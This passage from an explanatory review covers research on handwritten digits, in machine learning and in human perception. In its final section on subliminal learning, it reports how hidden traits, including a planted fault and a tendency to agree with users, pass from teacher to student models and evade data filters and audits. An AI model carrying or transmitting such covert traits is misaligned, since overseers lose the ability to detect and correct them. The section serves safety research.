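Encoders with more consistent directions within each type also tended to have more consistent directions across types (rank correlation 0.68 for the step from 2 to 3). Sonthalia's group sees a trend towards more abstract representations in stronger models. The correlation does not show that improving one kind of consistency would improve the other. Noisy steps lower both scores (see the correction above), so some correlation would appear even if the angles between directions were the same in every encoder.

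The sharing depends heavily on the concept. Sonthalia's group ran the same test on nine other changes, most of them from photographs of objects in different states:

| Change | Comparisons between types above the baseline |
|---|---|
| Dog to horse (photographs, sketches and other styles) | 99.3% |
| Young to old (faces and hands) | 94.6% |
| Clean to dirty | 51.8% |
| 2 to 3 | 46.9% |
| Dry to wet | 18.3% |

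A written 3 and three spheres share no visual cue for the number three, just as a wet road and a wet dog share none for wetness. By contrast, a horse has much the same outline in a photograph and a sketch, and wrinkles show age on both hands and faces.

Sonthalia and colleagues acknowledge that the pairs are the weakest part of the method. They match digits by distance in each encoder's own embedding space, assuming that a small distance means similar style, so two encoders may pair the same digits differently. The study also covers only the step from 2 to 3. A shared code for "three" should appear in the steps from 1 to 3 and from 3 to 4 as well, and a shared code for number should put the digits in order.

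*NumerosityVLM* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies counting with 10,800 artificial images that vary the number of objects separately from their size and arrangement. Linear probes could read the number from early stages of the image encoders in the vision-language models studied, and the models differed mainly in how their language part used it. That work concerns how many objects are in a picture, which even DINOv3's directions partly capture. The encoders trained without captions failed to link that count to a written 3.

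## Digits as a way to compare networks with people and brains

Many cognitive scientists treat image classifiers as models of human vision. To choose between two models, they need images that the two classify differently, and there are almost none among ordinary MNIST digits. If two networks each misclassify 0.5% of the test images, they disagree on at most 1% of them. People also read nearly all the digits correctly (estimates of their error range from 0.2% to 1.6%), so their answers match both networks' about equally well.

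A higher test accuracy does not make a network more like a person. In *Controversial Stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) give the example of a network that separates pets from wild animals by the traces cameras leave in photos, because owners photograph pets with phones and professionals photograph wild animals with better equipment. Such a network could be more accurate than a more human-like one on test images from the same source.

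### Images made to divide two models

Golan and his coauthors therefore made images on which two models had to disagree:

1. Choose two models, A and B, and two digits, such as 3 and 7.
2. Start from a 28 by 28 image of random noise.
3. Measure how strongly A sees a 3 and B sees a 7.
4. Adjust the pixels slightly to raise that measure, and repeat until it stops rising.
5. Keep the image if the measure has reached 0.75.

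The measure, which they call the controversiality score, is the smallest of four numbers:

score = min { p_A(3), 1 − p_A(7), p_B(7), 1 − p_B(3) }

Here p_A(3) is the probability that model A assigns to a 3 being present. Suppose A assigns 0.95 to a 3 and 0.02 to a 7, while B assigns 0.90 to a 7 and 0.10 to a 3. The score is the smallest of the four numbers 0.95, 0.98, 0.90 and 0.90, which is 0.90. If B also classified the image as a 3, p_B(7) would be close to zero, and so would the score. The probabilities for the ten digits need not add up to 1, because a person may see two digits in an image or none. Golan's group therefore replaced each model's softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for every digit, and rescaled the outputs to make the models' confidence comparable.

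When two models label an image differently, people cannot agree with both, so their answers always count against at least one. Adversarial examples do not guarantee this because they rely on the assumption that a small change leaves the true label the same, whereas here people judge the finished image.

The group compared nine models trained on MNIST, giving 36 pairs of models. Each pair could yield up to 90 images, one for each ordered pair of different digits.

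### Thirty judges

For each pair of models, the group picked 20 high-scoring images, balanced so that every digit was a target equally often. It added 100 ordinary test digits to these 720 images and showed all 820 to 30 people online. The participants rated the probability that each of the ten digits was present in each image, on a five-point scale from 0% to 100%, and received no feedback.

Each person thus produced 8,200 numbers, as did each model. A model's score is the correlation between its numbers and one person's, averaged over the 30 people. Because people differ, no model can match all of them perfectly. Golan and colleagues estimated the best achievable score, called the noise ceiling, by correlating each person's ratings with the average ratings of the other 29. A model that scores below this ceiling predicts a person's ratings less well than the average of the other people's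 ratings does.

| Model | How it reaches an answer | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| ABS | Finds the digit model that can draw the closest match | 1 |
| Gaussian kernel density | Measures closeness to all training images of each digit | 2 |
| Capsule network, reconstruction version | Redraws the image as each digit and compares the errors | 3 |
| Adversarially trained network, total change limited | Maps the image to labels | 4 |
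| Adversarially trained network, change per pixel limited | Maps the image to labels | 5 to 9 |
| Capsule network, ordinary version | Maps the image to labels | 5 to 9 |
| Predictive coding network | Maps the image to labels, with feedback between layers | 5 to 9 |
| Small convolutional network | Maps the image to labels | 5 to 9 |
| The same, also trained on non-digits | Maps the image to labels | 5 to 9 |

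ABS, the model that classifies a digit by drawing it, predicted people's ratings significantly better than all the other models, but no model reached the noise ceiling. ABS and the kernel density model are generative, meaning that they learn what images of each digit look like, while the discriminative models learn only which label goes with an image.

The images show why the models ranked this way. When the group generated an image to make two discriminative models disagree, it usually looked like meaningless texture to a person, even though one model was confident it was, for example, a 3 and the other a 7. When the disagreement was between a discriminative model and ABS, the image was almost always a readable digit, and it was the digit the image had been designed to make ABS recognize.

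The group also tested other explanations for the advantage of ABS. ABS has a separate network for each digit, but ten separate discriminative networks did no better than one. Features from a network trained on photographs did not help, and ABS kept its advantage when the stimuli started from real digits instead of noise. The small convolutional network still found digits in texture after training on scrambled digits, letters and patches of photographs as examples of "no digit".

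Golan's group suggests that human recognition may include generative inference, in which people somehow work out what could have produced the image. The evidence is mixed. On the 100 ordinary digits alone, the discriminative models predicted people's responses better than ABS did. The choice of images also favours models that can reject unreadable ones. Six of the nine models are discriminative, and the 15 pairs among them supplied 300 of the 720 images, many of which no person could read. A model scores better on those images simply by detecting no digit in them, which is a real but narrow similarity to people.

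The kernel density model's results are another reason for caution. It only compares pixels with stored images, yet it came second on MNIST, and it came last of seven when the group repeated the experiment with CIFAR-10 photographs. A hybrid model, trained both to label images and to judge how typical they are, came first on the photographs, but on the controversial images alone it was not significantly better than adversarially trained networks. The advantage of some generative training therefore also appeared on photographs, but the ranking of particular models changed. Golan and his coauthors also point out that handwriting is a special case because human movement produces it.

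### Speed, confidence and second answers

People take longer over a hard digit, vary in how sure they are of their answer, and sometimes answer differently when they see the same digit again. An ordinary network does the same amount of computing for every image and always gives the same answer for the same image. Rafiei, Shekhar and Rahnev built a network that behaves more like a person in these respects (*The neural network RTNet exhibits the signatures of human perceptual decision-making*, 2024).

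RTNet's weights are probability distributions instead of fixed numbers. For each image, the program draws a set of weights, runs the network and adds the resulting evidence to a running total for each digit. It repeats this with new weights until one digit's total reaches a threshold. The number of passes serves as the response time. A clear digit gets consistent evidence and reaches the threshold quickly, while an unclear one takes more passes. Lowering the threshold makes the answers faster and less accurate.

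Sixty people identified MNIST digits from 1 to 8, each shown for 300 milliseconds under light or heavy noise. In some trials they tried to be fast and in others accurate, and they rated their confidence from 1 to 4. Each of the 480 images appeared twice. On average, people gave different answers to the same image 36% of the time, and the neural network RTNet did so 20% of the time.

Rafiei and colleagues compared RTNet with three other networks that can produce response times, training 60 copies of each. They measured how well each network's accuracy, response time and confidence on individual images predicted those of each person. The table gives the results as a share of the noise ceiling.

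| Network | What counts as its response time | Accuracy | Response time | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTNet | Passes needed to reach the threshold | 62.5% | 79.6% | 64.8% |
| CNet | Steps of a signal that moves through the layers with delays | 16.1% | 20.3% | 40.5% |
| BLNet | Sweeps through layers that feed back into themselves | 0% | 64.4% | 54.1% |
| MSDNet | Layers used before an early exit | 16.1% | 50.0% | 51.3% |

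The paper reports the same accuracy share and identical test statistics for CNet and MSDNet, so one set of numbers is probably a copying error. That would not affect the response time results, where the differences are large.

RTNet also reproduced patterns that psychologists have found in simpler tasks. People, RTNet, CNet and BLNet took longer on errors than on correct answers, but MSDNet made its errors faster because most of them came from its early exits. All 60 people were slower on the noisier digits, as were 58 of the 60 copies of RTNet but only 23 copies of CNet.

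Rafiei's group calls this success "hardly surprising", because psychologists' older models also add up noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold and show the same patterns. Those models cannot take an image as input, so the new result is the prediction for individual digits. This result is weaker than the table suggests, because part of each correlation comes from the difference between easy and hard conditions. Within single conditions, RTNet beat each rival in seven or eight of 12 comparisons and was never significantly worse, but it predicted confidence no better than BLNet or MSDNet did.

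The match in overall accuracy is not evidence for any of the networks, because the researchers adjusted each one's noise until its accuracy matched people's. The networks differ in their layers as well as in how they produce response times, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the response-time mechanism. RTNet predicted the group's response times better than any single participant did, but its prediction averaged many copies of the network, which removes noise that one person's answers retain.

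Later work has found limits in RTNet. *Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation* acknowledges that RTNet underestimates how inconsistent people are. It also fitted the network's main settings to the average person, because RTNet runs too slowly to fit each participant. *Predicting human decision-making across task conditions via individuality transfer* reused the data from the 60 people, predicting each person with a network trained on the others. It reports that its network outperforms RTNet, although the two networks read about the same share of digits correctly.

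### Digits that divide people

A model of the average person leaves out the differences between people. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering and Manipulating Human Perceptual Variability*, adapted controversial images to study these differences. They assumed that an image on a network's boundary between two digits might also be ambiguous to people. To make the images look like handwriting, they used a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into a picture in small steps. At each step, they also adjusted the picture to bring one classifier's output closer to an even split between two digits, or to move two classifiers' outputs towards different digits.

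Four hundred people each labelled 500 of the images. After removing 154 people who failed attention checks, the group had 116,715 answers from 246 people to 19,943 images, a dataset it calls variMNIST. It counted an image as a success if at least 80% of the answers were one of the two intended digits and each of those digits got at least 10%. This test is weak because each image had only about six answers. An image meant to look like both a 3 and a 7 would pass if five people answered 3 and one answered 7, perhaps by pressing the wrong key.

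Before it was trained on people's answers, one network's uncertainty about an image had almost no relation to how much people disagreed about it (a rank correlation of 0.08). Further training on those answers raised the correlation to 0.74. The network's original boundary was therefore a poor guide to which images people find ambiguous, and a sharp category boundary inside a network need not lie where a person's does. Further training on one person's answers improved predictions of that person's choices by about five percentage points, with gains for 241 of the 246 people.

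Wei and colleagues then tried to generate images that people would disagree about. Eighteen new participants each labelled about 500 images, and the researchers fitted a network to each person. For every pair of people, they generated about 180 images that the two people's networks labelled as different digits. The pairs split between the two intended digits about 3 percentage points more often than they had on the first set of images. Among these splits, the share in which each person chose the digit their own network had predicted rose by about 12 points.

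The direction of the disagreements is better evidence than how often they occur, because people who often change their own answers will also disagree with each other by chance, but chance splits go both ways equally often. The rise in the intended direction means the networks had learned something stable about individuals from a few hundred answers. It does not explain why one person sees a 3, which could depend on how that person writes or which part of the image they look at. The group reports consistent results with photographs, and *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability* (2025) extends the method to facial expressions.

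In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) directly compared human and model uncertainty about digits. They used Ambiguous-MNIST, an existing dataset of images that an autoencoder generated by mixing the codes of two digits, with labels taken from a classifier's probabilities. They asked 480 people to judge samples of these images and of ordinary MNIST, answering "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits. Each image got about six judgements.

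| | Ordinary MNIST | Ambiguous-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Images on which all judges agreed | 60.4% | 19.5% |
| Images whose majority answer differed from the dataset's label | about 3% | about 33% |

For a third of the generated images, people's most common answer differed from the classifier's label. Networks trained on the classifier's labels learned them easily but did not reproduce people's uncertainty, while networks trained on people's answers reproduced it much better. Research that uses generated digits to study ambiguity therefore needs human judgements of them.

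The 3% for ordinary digits is far above the 0.15% of wrong labels that Northcutt's group found, but that group's workers checked only flagged images and saw the official label as an option. An MNIST label records what the writer meant to write, so a majority of six quick judges may have misread the digit.

### Digits in brain scans

Researchers can use brain imaging to test whether activity in a brain region depends on which digit a person is looking at. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, which changes with neural activity, in thousands of small blocks called voxels. Researchers train a classifier to predict from the voxel values which digit the person was looking at, much as they train a linear probe on a network's activations.

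Much of this work reuses one small dataset. A single participant looked at 100 handwritten digits, half of them 6s and half 9s, each flashing for 12.5 seconds. *Accurate Reconstruction of Image Stimuli From Human Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* describes the data as 3,092 voxels from the first three visual areas, V1 to V3. An early analysis told the 6s from the 9s with more than 70% accuracy, where guessing gets 50%. With 100 images, the margin of error at 70% is about 9 points either way, so the activity carries information about the digit. But these areas are laid out roughly as a map of the visual field, and a 6 has its loop at the bottom while a 9 has it at the top, so the classifier may have learned where the ink was, which a classifier trained on the pixels could do much better.

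Other researchers use the same scans to reconstruct the picture the person saw. *Neural encoding with unsupervised spiking convolutional neural network* notes that the dataset includes 2,000 further 6s and 9s for this purpose and that the usual split leaves only ten images for testing. A program that has learned from the extra digits can draw a convincing 6 once it has identified the image as a 6, so a convincing reconstruction may require little more than telling a 6 from a 9. A drawing that also matched the slant or thickness of that particular 6 would be better evidence.

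*Brain Decoding-Classification of Hand Written Digits from fMRI Data Employing Bayesian Networks* (Yargholi and Hossein-Zadeh, 2016) used all ten digits. Three people each saw 1,000 MNIST images over four sessions, one second per image. The usual classifier, naive Bayes, treats voxels as independent once the digit is known. Yargholi and Hossein-Zadeh added links between voxels whose activity varies together, which significantly improved classification in each of the four lobes of the brain. The voxels their method selected were mainly in language areas, which would fit people silently naming the digits.

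That interpretation is uncertain, because participants were asked to watch for a green dot and nobody checked whether they read the digits. Like any probe, the classifier may pick up information that the brain does not use. To support a comparison with networks, researchers would have to show that a network's activations predict the brain's responses to new digits better than the pixels do.

### Digits delivered to living neurons

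Ciampi, Iannello and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Inspired Visual Pattern Recognition via Biological Reservoir Computing*, presented digits to cortical neurons grown from mouse stem cells on a chip with 4,096 electrodes, which can both stimulate the cells and record from them. In reservoir computing, a fixed system with complicated behaviour (the reservoir) transforms the input, and only a linear classifier on its output learns.

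The group took 200 random MNIST digits, reduced their resolution and assigned each pixel to a pair of neighbouring electrodes. The darker the pixel, the more likely its pair was to deliver a pulse. For 10 milliseconds after each digit, the program counted the electrical spikes at every electrode outside a square around the stimulated area, so that the signal had to travel through the cells to be counted. The linear classifier then learned to identify the digit from these counts.

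Accuracy averaged 37%, 34% and 33% in sessions on three days, against about 9% when the group shuffled the responses across electrodes. The neurons therefore passed on some information about the digit's identity. When trained on the first day's responses and tested on later ones, the classifier scored 32% and 28%, which suggests that the cultures' responses drifted.

The same set-up did much better on simpler patterns, getting 98% on four single points, 92% on bars at four angles and about 71% on ten digits shaped like those of an electronic clock. For comparison, Ciampi and colleagues simulated a reservoir of 4,096 artificial units with similar noise. It did better than the neurons on the bars and worse on the points. On handwritten digits, the neurons did about as well as the simulation on several digits, but not on all ten.

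The comparison lacks a raw-pixel baseline on the reduced images. Nielsen's simple classifiers scored about twice as high as the neurons after learning from only 100 full-size digits. Testing them at the lower resolution would narrow that gap, but the neurons probably lost much more information than they made easier to use. The timing of the responses supports this. Classification was most accurate with spikes from the first 5 milliseconds after a clock digit and the first 10 after a handwritten one, roughly the time a signal takes to cross one or two connections. Later activity, when the cells had more time to influence one another, made the classification worse.

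All the training took place in the linear classifier, so the neurons did not learn to recognize digits. The experiment shows that a culture can respond differently to different digits, and it measures how stable those responses are from day to day. Ciampi's group suggests that living tissue might use less energy than conventional hardware, but it did not measure its system's energy use.

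## How a network learns digits from another network's responses to noise

Nearly every digit classifier, including the linear one attached to the mouse neurons, learns from labelled digits. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues trained a small network that learned to recognize MNIST digits without any digits or labels in its training data. Its training images were random noise, and it learned to copy another network's responses to them on three outputs that had no assigned meaning. They called the effect subliminal learning and studied it mainly in language models, where a preference for owls can pass from one model to another through lists of numbers.

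### Three spare outputs

Researchers call it distillation when they train one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated the digit experiment 100 times with different random seeds. Their procedure was:

1. Give a network random weights and keep a copy. The network has two hidden layers of 256 units and 13 outputs, ten for the digits and three spare.
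2. Train the original on 50,000 labelled MNIST images, with a loss that uses only the ten digit outputs. This network is the teacher.
3. Make 60,000 noise images by giving every pixel a random value.
4. Train the untouched copy, the student, on the noise images. Its loss is the mismatch between its three spare outputs and the teacher's, after softmax has turned each set into probabilities.
5. Test the student's ten digit outputs on the MNIST test set.

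The student classified 55.3% of the test digits correctly on average, compared with 10% for guessing. Cloud's group had reported more than 50%. Single runs ranged from 26% to 76%, so any one run is weak evidence. The student does much worse than a linear classifier trained on labelled digits, which gets about 92%, but nothing in its training seems to explain why it does better than guessing.

Training the teacher on digits leaves the weights into its three spare outputs unchanged, because those outputs don't affect the loss. But training does change the hidden layers, and the spare outputs are weighted sums of the last hidden layer, so they shift for every image, including noise. To reproduce that shift, the student has to change its own hidden layers. The weights into its digit outputs keep their random starting values, so everything it learns about digits must be in its hidden layers.

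### Which controls matter

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, ran the main controls on a smaller network, with one hidden layer of 100 units and 20 spare outputs. Their teacher got 96.4% of the test digits right.

| Student | Accuracy on test digits |
|---|---|
| Same starting weights as the teacher | 75.2% |
| The same, with all output weights frozen | 73.1% |
| Different starting weights | 9.5% |
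| Hidden layer frozen, only the spare outputs' weights learn | 8.4% |
| No training | 8.4% |

The last two rows have to agree, because the student's answers cannot change if neither the hidden layer nor the digit outputs' weights change. This control mostly checks the code. The second row shows that changes to the hidden layer alone account for nearly all of the effect. The third row shows that a good teacher is not enough, because a student that began from different random weights learned nothing about digits from a teacher that also reached about 96%.

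The student picks up the teacher's own labelling rule, not only general features, such as edges, that any digit classifier would share. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) tested this with teachers trained on scrambled labels, so that a teacher might answer 4 for every 3 and 5 for every 4. The students inherited the scrambled labels at rates above chance, although they had never received them. General features would not explain this, because they favour no particular labelling.

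Li and colleagues' control with different starting weights changes both the hidden layers and the output weights, so it cannot support their claim that a shared start is a strict prerequisite. Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Noise*, treated the outputs of an MNIST network as two separate heads, one for the spare signals and one for the digits. They conclude that the transfer depends on compatible output heads and does not need closely matched starting weights. This makes sense because the student's digit outputs are never trained. A student that copied the teacher's hidden activations perfectly would still give random answers if its digit output weights were unrelated to the teacher's.

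### Why a shared start helps

Cloud's group explained the effect with an argument about gradients. Write θ₀ for the shared starting weights, as one long list, and Δ for the change that training made to the teacher's weights. Let a(x, θ) be the spare outputs of a network with weights θ on a noise image x. If Δ is small, the gap between the teacher's spare outputs and the student's is approximately

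a(x, θ₀ + Δ) − a(x, θ₀) ≈ J(x)Δ

J(x) is a table with a row for each spare output and a column for each weight. Each entry gives how fast that output changes as that weight changes. Suppose the student's loss is half the squared gap, averaged over the noise images. With a learning rate η, its first gradient step is then

first step = η × average of J(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ = ηFΔ

where F is the average of J(x)ᵀJ(x). The dot product of this step with Δ shows whether it goes the teacher's way:

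Δ · ηFΔ = η × average of ‖J(x)Δ‖² ≥ 0

Because an average of squares cannot be negative, the student's first step either has a component towards the teacher's weights or is at right angles to that direction.

One more line connects the step to digits. If the teacher took a single small step on the digit loss, with gradient g and learning rate η′, then Δ = −η′g. The student's step changes the digit loss by approximately

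g · ηFΔ = −(η/η′) × Δ · FΔ ≤ 0

so the digit loss falls or stays the same, even though the student's training never uses it.

Suppose a network has two weights and one spare output, training moved the teacher's weights by Δ = (3, 1), and J is (1, 2) for a particular noise image. The spare output then changes by 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5, and the student's step points along 5 × (1, 2) = (5, 10). That step is 45 degrees away from Δ, so it still moves the student partly in the teacher's direction. If J were (1, −3), the spare output would not change, and the student would learn nothing from that image.

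If the two networks start with different weights, the gap between their spare outputs is no longer J(x)Δ. Most of it is the difference between two unrelated random networks, mixed with the effect of the teacher's training. A hidden unit in one network also has no particular relation to the unit in the same position in the other. The student's first step can therefore point towards or away from Δ, so the guarantee no longer holds.

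Madl used the argument to predict accuracy by computing the cosine between the student's first step and Δ before training any student. Over 54 kinds of noise, the cosine had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the accuracy that students later reached. Neither the length of the first step nor how closely the student ended up matching the spare outputs predicted accuracy. For noise made of fine, rapidly changing detail, the cosine predicted 81.5% accuracy and the students reached 82.5%, although Madl had expected this noise to work badly because digits are smooth.

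The argument assumes that the teacher has not moved far. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, varied the teacher's learning rate and found that as the teacher moved farther, the student's accuracy first rose along with the teacher's and then fell. This happened in both ordinary networks and quantum neural networks, whose adjustable parameters control operations on quantum bits. The quantum students reached 95% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy on MNIST when trained to copy the teachers' spare outputs on noise.

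They also tried a harder test, in which the student copied only the teacher's ordinary digit outputs on MNIST images. The teacher's makers had given it a hidden fault by training it to confuse trousers with sandals in Fashion-MNIST. The quantum student picked up the confusion at 95% of the teacher's rate, a narrow ordinary network at about 41%, and convolutional networks hardly at all. Spare outputs on noise thus transmit an unusually large amount of information, at least for ordinary networks.

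### Small pushes over many steps

Cloud's argument covers only the first training step, when the student still has the shared starting weights. The student in Kitkana and Arora's experiment takes nearly 300 steps, and the later ones may not help it recognize digits. Kitkana and Arora therefore measured the cosine between the gradients of the student's copying loss and its digit loss throughout training.

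The cosine between the two gradients was positive on 78% of steps but averaged only 0.0075, an angle of about 89.6 degrees. Two random directions in a space with one dimension for each of the network's roughly 270,000 weights and biases would typically have a cosine of around 0.002, positive or negative. Tiny pushes that usually go the same way can add up over hundreds of steps, while random ones mostly cancel.

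To test whether the pushes cause the learning, Kitkana and Arora removed them. Whenever the copying gradient c and the digit gradient g had a positive dot product, they replaced c with

c − (c · g / ‖g‖²) g

which is c without its component along g. The student's accuracy fell from 55.3% to 10.1%, but it copied the spare outputs just as well as before. So the part of each update that teaches digits is a by-product, and the student can do its assigned task without it.

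The test is slightly lopsided because Kitkana and Arora removed the copying gradient's component along the digit gradient only when the two pointed the same way. The altered training therefore lost the components that helped digit classification but kept those that hurt it, which would lower accuracy by itself. Removing the component in both cases would be a cleaner test. The projection is also not a practical defence, since computing g requires labelled examples of the trait one wants to keep out.

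They also tried liminal training, a defence that other researchers had found to work in small language models. It adds a penalty that keeps the student's outputs close to their starting values early in training and then fades out. This weakened the alignment during the first pass through the data, but the student caught up as the penalty faded and reached 49.0%.

### Training the biases alone

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues proposed an explanation of subliminal learning in language models in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (June 2026). A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that a researcher adds to a model's activations to shift its behaviour, for example towards talking about cats. Blank's group argued that a language model with a trait behaves much as if someone had added such a vector, and that the student learns to add a similar one.

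Blank and colleagues then tested whether this also explains the digit network. In a fully connected network, a unit's bias acts much like a steering vector, since it adds the same amount for every image. They froze the student's weights and trained only its biases on the spare outputs. Its accuracy stayed close to 10%, whereas training the whole network worked, even with plain gradient descent. They therefore leave the digit case to future work.

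The failure is not surprising, because the same shift on every input can produce a preference for cats, but reading digits requires a different response to each of ten classes, which a fixed shift cannot easily produce. A weakness of the test is that the student could adjust only 512 numbers, the biases of two hidden layers with 256 units each, which may partly explain its failure.

### Number of outputs, and why noise

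Li and colleagues' September analysis starts from the same gradients but follows them to the digit logits. Take a noise image n and a digit image x, and let K be a table that measures how much a change of weights that alters the hidden units on n also alters them on x. Let W_d and W_s be the weights of the digit outputs and the spare outputs. For a teacher that took one step on x, the student's first step changes its digit logits on x by approximately

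ηη′ × M Mᵀ (target − probabilities), where M = W_d K W_sᵀ

In an untrained network, the vector v = target − probabilities is about 0.9 for the correct digit and −0.1 for each of the others. The product v · M Mᵀv equals ‖Mᵀv‖², which again cannot be negative, so the logits move on balance towards the correct digit. This is Cloud's result in another form, and the formula also shows where the signal can get lost.

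One place is W_s, because everything the student learns has to pass through the spare outputs. In Li and colleagues' experiments, accuracy rose steeply as the spare outputs increased from one to ten, then levelled off at up to about 83%. A forum post, *zroe1's Shortform*, found a sign of the same bottleneck inside a student network: the number of directions that stood out in the weights of its last hidden layer roughly matched the number of spare outputs. Three spare outputs would then teach the student roughly three directions. When the loss compares softmax probabilities, as Kitkana and Arora's does, only the differences between the three logits matter, which leaves two. Hinton and Salakhutdinov's autoencoder had shown that even two numbers can partly separate the digits.

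Transfer also depends on K. If a student's updates on some kind of image hardly affect its hidden units on digits, K is near zero and nothing transfers. Li and colleagues argue that noise varies in every direction and so affects all the hidden units, while real images affect only some. In their tests, students trained on noise did better than students trained on real MNIST images, and students trained on a single constant image learned almost nothing. These results fit the argument, but Li and colleagues compared accuracies and did not measure K for each kind of image. Madl's cosine, which can be measured before training, is better evidence that the choice of noise matters through the geometry of the weights.

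Li and colleagues write that the formula guarantees alignment, but the guarantee holds only for one teacher step, one image and one student step. Over many steps, two more terms appear, one from the drift of the weights and one from the teacher's training on other images. Li and colleagues assume that these terms average out. Kitkana and Arora measured weak but mostly positive alignment in this network, which is consistent with that assumption.

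### What carries over to language models

The effect also occurs in language models. Li and colleagues instructed Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B to love cats and had it continue lists of numbers. A copy trained on those numbers named the cat as its favourite animal in 91% of answers, compared with 3% for both the original model and a copy trained on numbers from an uninstructed model. This is a safety concern because companies often train new models on the outputs of older ones, and filtering such data for unwanted content would not catch a trait hidden in numbers.

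The gradient argument also applies to an instructed teacher, with one change. This teacher has the same weights as the student, so there is no weight change Δ as there was in the digit experiment. In *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher a known steering vector and derived the same formula, with the vector as Δ. The student's first step again points along FΔ rather than Δ, and continued training gradually corrects the distortion.

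Their work also shows why the digit experiment is an easy case. The digit student receives the teacher's exact probabilities for every noise image, whereas a language model's student usually receives only words or numbers sampled at random from the teacher's probabilities. When Chen's group supplied the full probabilities, the student recovered the vector almost exactly from a few hundred examples. With sampled text, it fell well short even after tens of thousands, because the steps that correct the distortion also amplify the sampling noise.

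The need for a shared start carries over much less well to language models. Blank and colleagues found no transfer between Qwen2.5-7B and a model from another family, or from Qwen2.5-7B to four other sizes of Qwen2.5. But in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. Some of those models differ in size, so they cannot have had the same starting weights. Together, these results show that transfer between models is unreliable but does not require a shared start.

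Madl's experiments suggest a reason. Madl trained teachers to favour one word, such as "seven", and left that word out of the student's loss. The student's probability of producing it still rose from less than 0.01% to about 50%. The student picked up the preference through words with similar output weights, such as "eight" and "six", whose probabilities had also risen in the teacher. Removing the overlap between the output weights of "seven" and those of its neighbours reduced the transfer to under 0.1%, while an equally large random edit had no effect. Models trained on similar text tend to learn similar relations between words, so their outputs are compatible even if the models start from different weights. The spare outputs of a digit network have no such meaning, so their weights match only if someone copied them. This fits Brockers and colleagues' claim that compatible outputs are what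 matters.

Other traits seem to pass from teacher to student through the hidden layers, as the ability to read digits does. In Madl's students, a tendency to agree with the user reached 63% of the teacher's level, and four methods of auditing the data or the student did not detect it.

The steering-vector explanation is disputed even for language models. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) found that students of a steered teacher imitated its vector, but students of an instructed teacher did not, although they acquired the preference just as well. Training only a steering vector on an instructed teacher's numbers failed to transfer the preference, much as bias-only training failed on digits. The two groups ran their main number experiments on different models, but both also studied Llama-3.1-8B. On that model, Blank's group found that a single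 vector largely accounted for a preference passed on through paraphrased text, whereas Hadley and Gultepe used lists of numbers.

The training method matters far more for language models than for digits. Blank and colleagues got the effect only with an optimiser such as Adam, which scales the update for each weight separately, and only with low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA and reports that the preference weakens or vanishes if the model's standing instructions change between training and testing. A forum post, *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, reports the effect with full fine-tuning, given enough data and a suitable learning rate. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) obtained it with plain gradient descent after searching for suitable settings. The digit experiment trains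 every weight and works with plain gradient descent, so subliminal learning in general is not a by-product of LoRA.

A preference for cats is still different from reading digits, which is a skill the student lacked. In a closer parallel, *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested whether a language model could learn in this way to predict the outputs of a small random network. That network's function is arbitrary and appears in no training text, and the teacher had needed 50,000 examples to learn it. The student acquired some of this ability, but the experiment shows only that such transfer is possible, not how often or under what conditions it happens.
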